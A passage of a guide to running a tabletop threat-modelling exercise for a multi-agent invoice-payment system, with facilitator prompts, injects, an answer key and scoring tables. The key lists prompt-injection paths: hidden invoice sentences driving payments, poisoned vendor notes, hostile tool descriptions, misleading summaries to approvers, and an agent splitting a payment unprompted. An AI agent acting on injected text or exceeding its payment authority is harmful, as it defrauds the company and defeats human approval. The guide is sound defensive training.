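| 12:15–12:40 | Ranking and defences | Grade the scenarios and choose defences | Two defences, each with the step it cuts |
| 12:40–13:00 | Debrief | Compare the results with the goals | Actions with owners and dates |

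These parts fill the whole four hours. A group that wants a break should book extra time instead of shortening the debrief.

**Briefing.** The facilitator goes through the description and asks, "Which agent can move money?" and "Who outside the company can send us text?" The facilitator also tells participants that everything on an inject card is true, because in the exercise that Švábenský and colleagues ran, some teams suspected an attack and refused to open the exercise's own emails. The common mistake is to let the most experienced person explain the system's flaws before the others have looked. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls this reliance on special talent the "Hero Threat Modeler" and states that everyone can do threat modelling.

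**Mapping.** The teams draw for 30 minutes, then spend 15 comparing their maps with the finished one and adding missing arrows in the second colour. This corrects early omissions before they affect the rest of the morning, and the colours let the observer see what each team found by itself. Useful questions are "Who reads this later?", "What comes back along this arrow?" and "Whose permission is this agent using?" Teams often lose time redrawing the map to make it neat. A rough map with the vendor notes is more useful than a neat one without them, and the manifesto says that no single view is ideal.

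**Finding threats.** Participants work alone for five minutes, so that the first idea does not set the direction for everyone. They then pool their ideas for 20 minutes and open the catalogue for the last 15. The facilitator asks, "How would this text reach Payer?" and "What could go wrong on a day when nobody attacks us?" If a team focuses too much on one technique, such as by listing ten versions of the hidden sentence in an invoice, the facilitator can ask for a threat that would remain if every agent ignored hidden instructions.

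**Writing a scenario.** Each team chooses a threat that ends in a payment and spends 30 minutes filling in the template. The teams then swap scenarios and spend 15 minutes looking for a condition that may be false. They ask "What must be true for this step to work?" and "How could we check that next week?" The usual mistake is to write "the AI is fooled" beside every step, which doesn't identify the agent or give anyone something to test.

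**Playing the incident.** The facilitator picks one of the scenarios and changes a detail so that the team that wrote it can't recite the answer. The facilitator then opens play by showing the teams one of the scenario's visible traces. This opening takes nine minutes, and each inject (a new development in the incident) takes twelve. For each inject, the teams spend four minutes deciding separately, six comparing decisions and two recording them. The facilitator asks, "What do you know, and what are you assuming?" and "Who can do that, and can we reach them now?"

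Teams focused on the technical problem often forget the people affected. In the third run that Švábenský and colleagues describe, five of the twelve teams never completed the step of communicating with the simulated employees. In this exercise, someone has to call the bank, the vendor and the approver.

Instructors in the same exercise found it hard to know when to help a team that seemed stuck, because a team that was late on one task could be making progress on others. One team took 30 minutes to visit the compromised website, about twice the average, but it had completed four other tasks first. The facilitator should therefore fix a few prompts in advance. For example, if nobody has asked by the eighth minute who can stop Payer, the facilitator asks.

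**Ranking and defences.** The group spends ten minutes grading the likelihood and harm of each scenario as low, moderate or high, since there is no time to estimate probabilities. In the remaining 15 minutes, each team chooses two defences for its own scenario. For each defence, the team asks which step it makes harder, what an attacker could still do and which genuine payments it would delay. Some teams keep improving the attack instead, which the manifesto calls "Admiration for the Problem".

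**Debrief.** The facilitator reveals the key and asks whether the teams met the goals, and why or why not. CoSN (2025), an association for school technology staff, suggests two more questions that suit this exercise: "What did we forget?" and "What surprised you?" The debrief should end with actions that somebody can check, such as "Anna will give the accounts department a way to stop Payer by 1 March", rather than a lesson such as "communicate better". CoSN also recommends scheduling another exercise to test whether the improvements work.

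A twenty-minute debrief may be too short. Vykopal and colleagues report that trainees consistently wanted more time to compare decisions and hear the reasoning behind the scenario. ENISA recommends following the immediate debrief, or "hotwash", with a "coldwash" days or weeks later. In a half-hour meeting the following week, the group could discuss what it missed and check progress on the actions.

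### The three injects

ENISA advises against decisions with an obvious or yes-or-no answer. It also suggests writing the expected actions into each inject, so the observer knows what to look for.

| Inject | Assumption it tests | Expected actions |
|---|---|---|
| The approver phones: "I've had 40 payment requests in ten minutes, all marked urgent." | A person examines every large payment | Hold the queue, approve nothing in bulk, and find out what is producing the requests |
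| A project manager mentions: "On Monday we connected a vendor's own agent to Orchestrator." | All text from vendors enters through Reader | Disconnect the agent for now, redraw the map, and check what it has sent |
| An engineer reports: "The logs show what Payer did, but not which agent asked." | The company can trace a payment to its cause | Stop Payer, search other records, and assign someone to fix the logs |

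Forty requests in ten minutes leave the approver 15 seconds for each. A second approver would raise that only to 30 seconds. MAESTRO's half-hour worksheet suggests limits on batch size and a minimum review time. But at two minutes per request, one approver would need 80 minutes to clear the queue, so the team has to decide which payments can wait. If the team answers only that the approver should be careful, the facilitator can ask what happens to a request that nobody answers.

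After the second inject, a vendor's text can reach Payer in two arrows on the map instead of three. The text bypasses Reader, so a rule that limits Reader to fixed fields no longer blocks it. A good team will notice that this affects the scenarios it wrote earlier. The vendor may be honest, since somebody else could have deceived its agent. Disconnecting the agent causes little disruption, because the vendor can still send its invoices by email.

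The third inject comes last because it removes the evidence the teams would like to use. An attacker may have deceived Orchestrator, another program may have posed as Orchestrator, or Payer may have acted on its own. Each case needs a different repair, but stopping Payer is a sensible first step in all three. The team can then compare the payments with Orchestrator's records. A payment without a matching order would make it less likely that an attacker deceived Orchestrator.

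### Scoring the work

The planners prepare a key of paths from the finished map:

| | Path | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email, Reader, Orchestrator, Payer, bank | A hidden sentence leads to a payment |
| 2 | Email, Reader, vendor notes, Checker, Orchestrator, Payer, bank | A false note supports a false account |
| 3 | Registration form, vendor records, Checker, Orchestrator, Payer, bank | A changed record makes a false account look correct |
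| 4 | Email, Reader, Orchestrator, Payer, approver, bank | A misleading summary wins approval |
| 5 | Email, Reader, Orchestrator, Messenger, vendors | Vendors receive a fraudulent request |
| 6 | Vendor records, Checker, Orchestrator, Messenger, outsider | Vendors' details leak |
| 7 | Payment server, Payer, bank | A hostile tool description changes a payment |
| 8 | Same-day instruction, Payer, bank | Payer splits a large payment, with no attacker |

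The observer records four results for each team:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Paths found | Paths in the key that the team listed with every component in order, out of eight |
| Completeness of the scenario | Template fields specific enough for someone to check, out of eight; the field for conditions counts only if every step has one |
| Unfounded threats | Threats that contradict the description or the map, as a share of all the threats listed |
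| Defences tied to a step | Defences that name a step and explain how they change it, as a share of all those proposed |

If a team finds a valid path that isn't in the key, the facilitator adds it for everyone. The four results should stay separate, because a single total would let a team make up for missed paths by filling in the form neatly.

Suppose two teams both write about the fourth path:

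| Field | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and access | A hacker | A stranger who can email an invoice but has no login |
| Entry point | The invoice mailbox | The invoice mailbox |
| Path | Email to AI to bank | Email, Reader, Orchestrator, Payer, approver, bank |
| Condition at each step | The AI is fooled | (1) The mailbox accepts unknown senders. (2) Reader may send prose. (3) Orchestrator can order a payment without Checker's report. (4) Payer copies invoice text into its summary. (5) The approver relies on the summary. |
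| Boundary crossed | Blank | Between Reader's report, which carries no authority, and Orchestrator's order to pay |
| Asset lost | Money | $14,000 for each approved invoice |
| Visible traces | Something in the logs | An order to Payer with no earlier report from Checker |
| Assumption that would make the scenario fail | The AI is good enough | The approver compares the account with the vendor records |
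| Defences | Better prompts, training and monitoring | Code rejects orders without Checker's report (step 3); the approval screen shows the account from the vendor records (step 5); more monitoring |

The weak answer earns one of the eight completeness points, for the entry point, and none of its three defences names a step. The strong answer earns all eight points, and two of its three defences count. The third, "more monitoring", does not count because it could mean almost anything.

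The other two measures are needed because a facilitator who counted only threats could rank a weak team above a strong one. Suppose the weak team listed twelve threats, five of them unfounded, and found two paths in the key, while the strong team listed nine threats, one of them unfounded, and found six paths.

### Checking what people learned

A good score on the day may reflect the facilitator's hints or one talented team member more than learning. Feedback forms don't show whether people learned, either. After the third run of the exercise that Švábenský and colleagues describe, 29 of the 36 trainees found it beneficial for practical applications, but the researchers left measuring its effect on skills to future work. ENISA uses the Kirkpatrick model, which separates people's reaction to an exercise from what they learn, how they behave afterwards and what the organisation gains. To measure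 learning, it suggests assessments before and after the exercise.

The company can base these assessments on a second architecture that no participant has seen. This could be a clinic's appointment system, for example, in which one agent reads patients' messages, another books appointments, a third looks up medical files and a fourth sends reminders. The planners draw two versions, A and B, with different connections and six planted paths in each. Each participant works alone for 20 minutes on one version a few days before the exercise, and for 20 minutes on the other a few days after it. Participants don't see the answers until both tests are over.

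Half the participants should start with A and half with B, in case one version is harder. Suppose the groups find these numbers of paths on average:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2 (version A) | 4 (version B) |
| Second group | 3 (version B) | 3 (version A) |
| Both groups | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The first group's results alone would suggest a gain of two paths, and the second group's would suggest no gain. Together they suggest that the gain is one path and that version A is harder by about one path. The scorer should not know which answers were given before the exercise, and should also count unfounded threats, because people can find more paths just by guessing more.

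One session is too small to rule out chance, so the company should combine results from several. ENISA suggests observing people at work to assess their behaviour. For example, three months after the exercise, the company could check whether anyone updated the map when an agent last gained a tool.

### Beginners, developers and experienced testers

NIST recommends training people in their roles before an exercise if they haven't already been trained. Beginners could therefore start with a half-hour lesson on reading a map. They then receive the finished map and spend the mapping time following one invoice through it. PentesterLab advises starting with a single problem and adding complications later, so beginners need only the first inject and the first four paths in the key.

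For developers, the session can replace the invoice system with a change they are about to make, such as giving one of their own agents access to customer records. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020) encourages teams to start simple and grow from there instead of stopping everything to create the perfect threat model. The developers can limit the map to the change and the components it touches, then turn each condition in their scenario into an automated test. The planners need a new answer key, which they should expect to be incomplete because nobody knows all the flaws in a real design yet.

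The facilitator can give experienced testers a description that contains one false statement, such as that Checker cannot read the vendor notes, and a log extract that contradicts it. These testers also receive a list of existing defences and must find a path that is still open. The facilitator can deliver the second and third injects together. Testers may be tempted to spend the morning writing clever hostile invoices, so the scoring should credit only an attack's path and conditions, not its wording.
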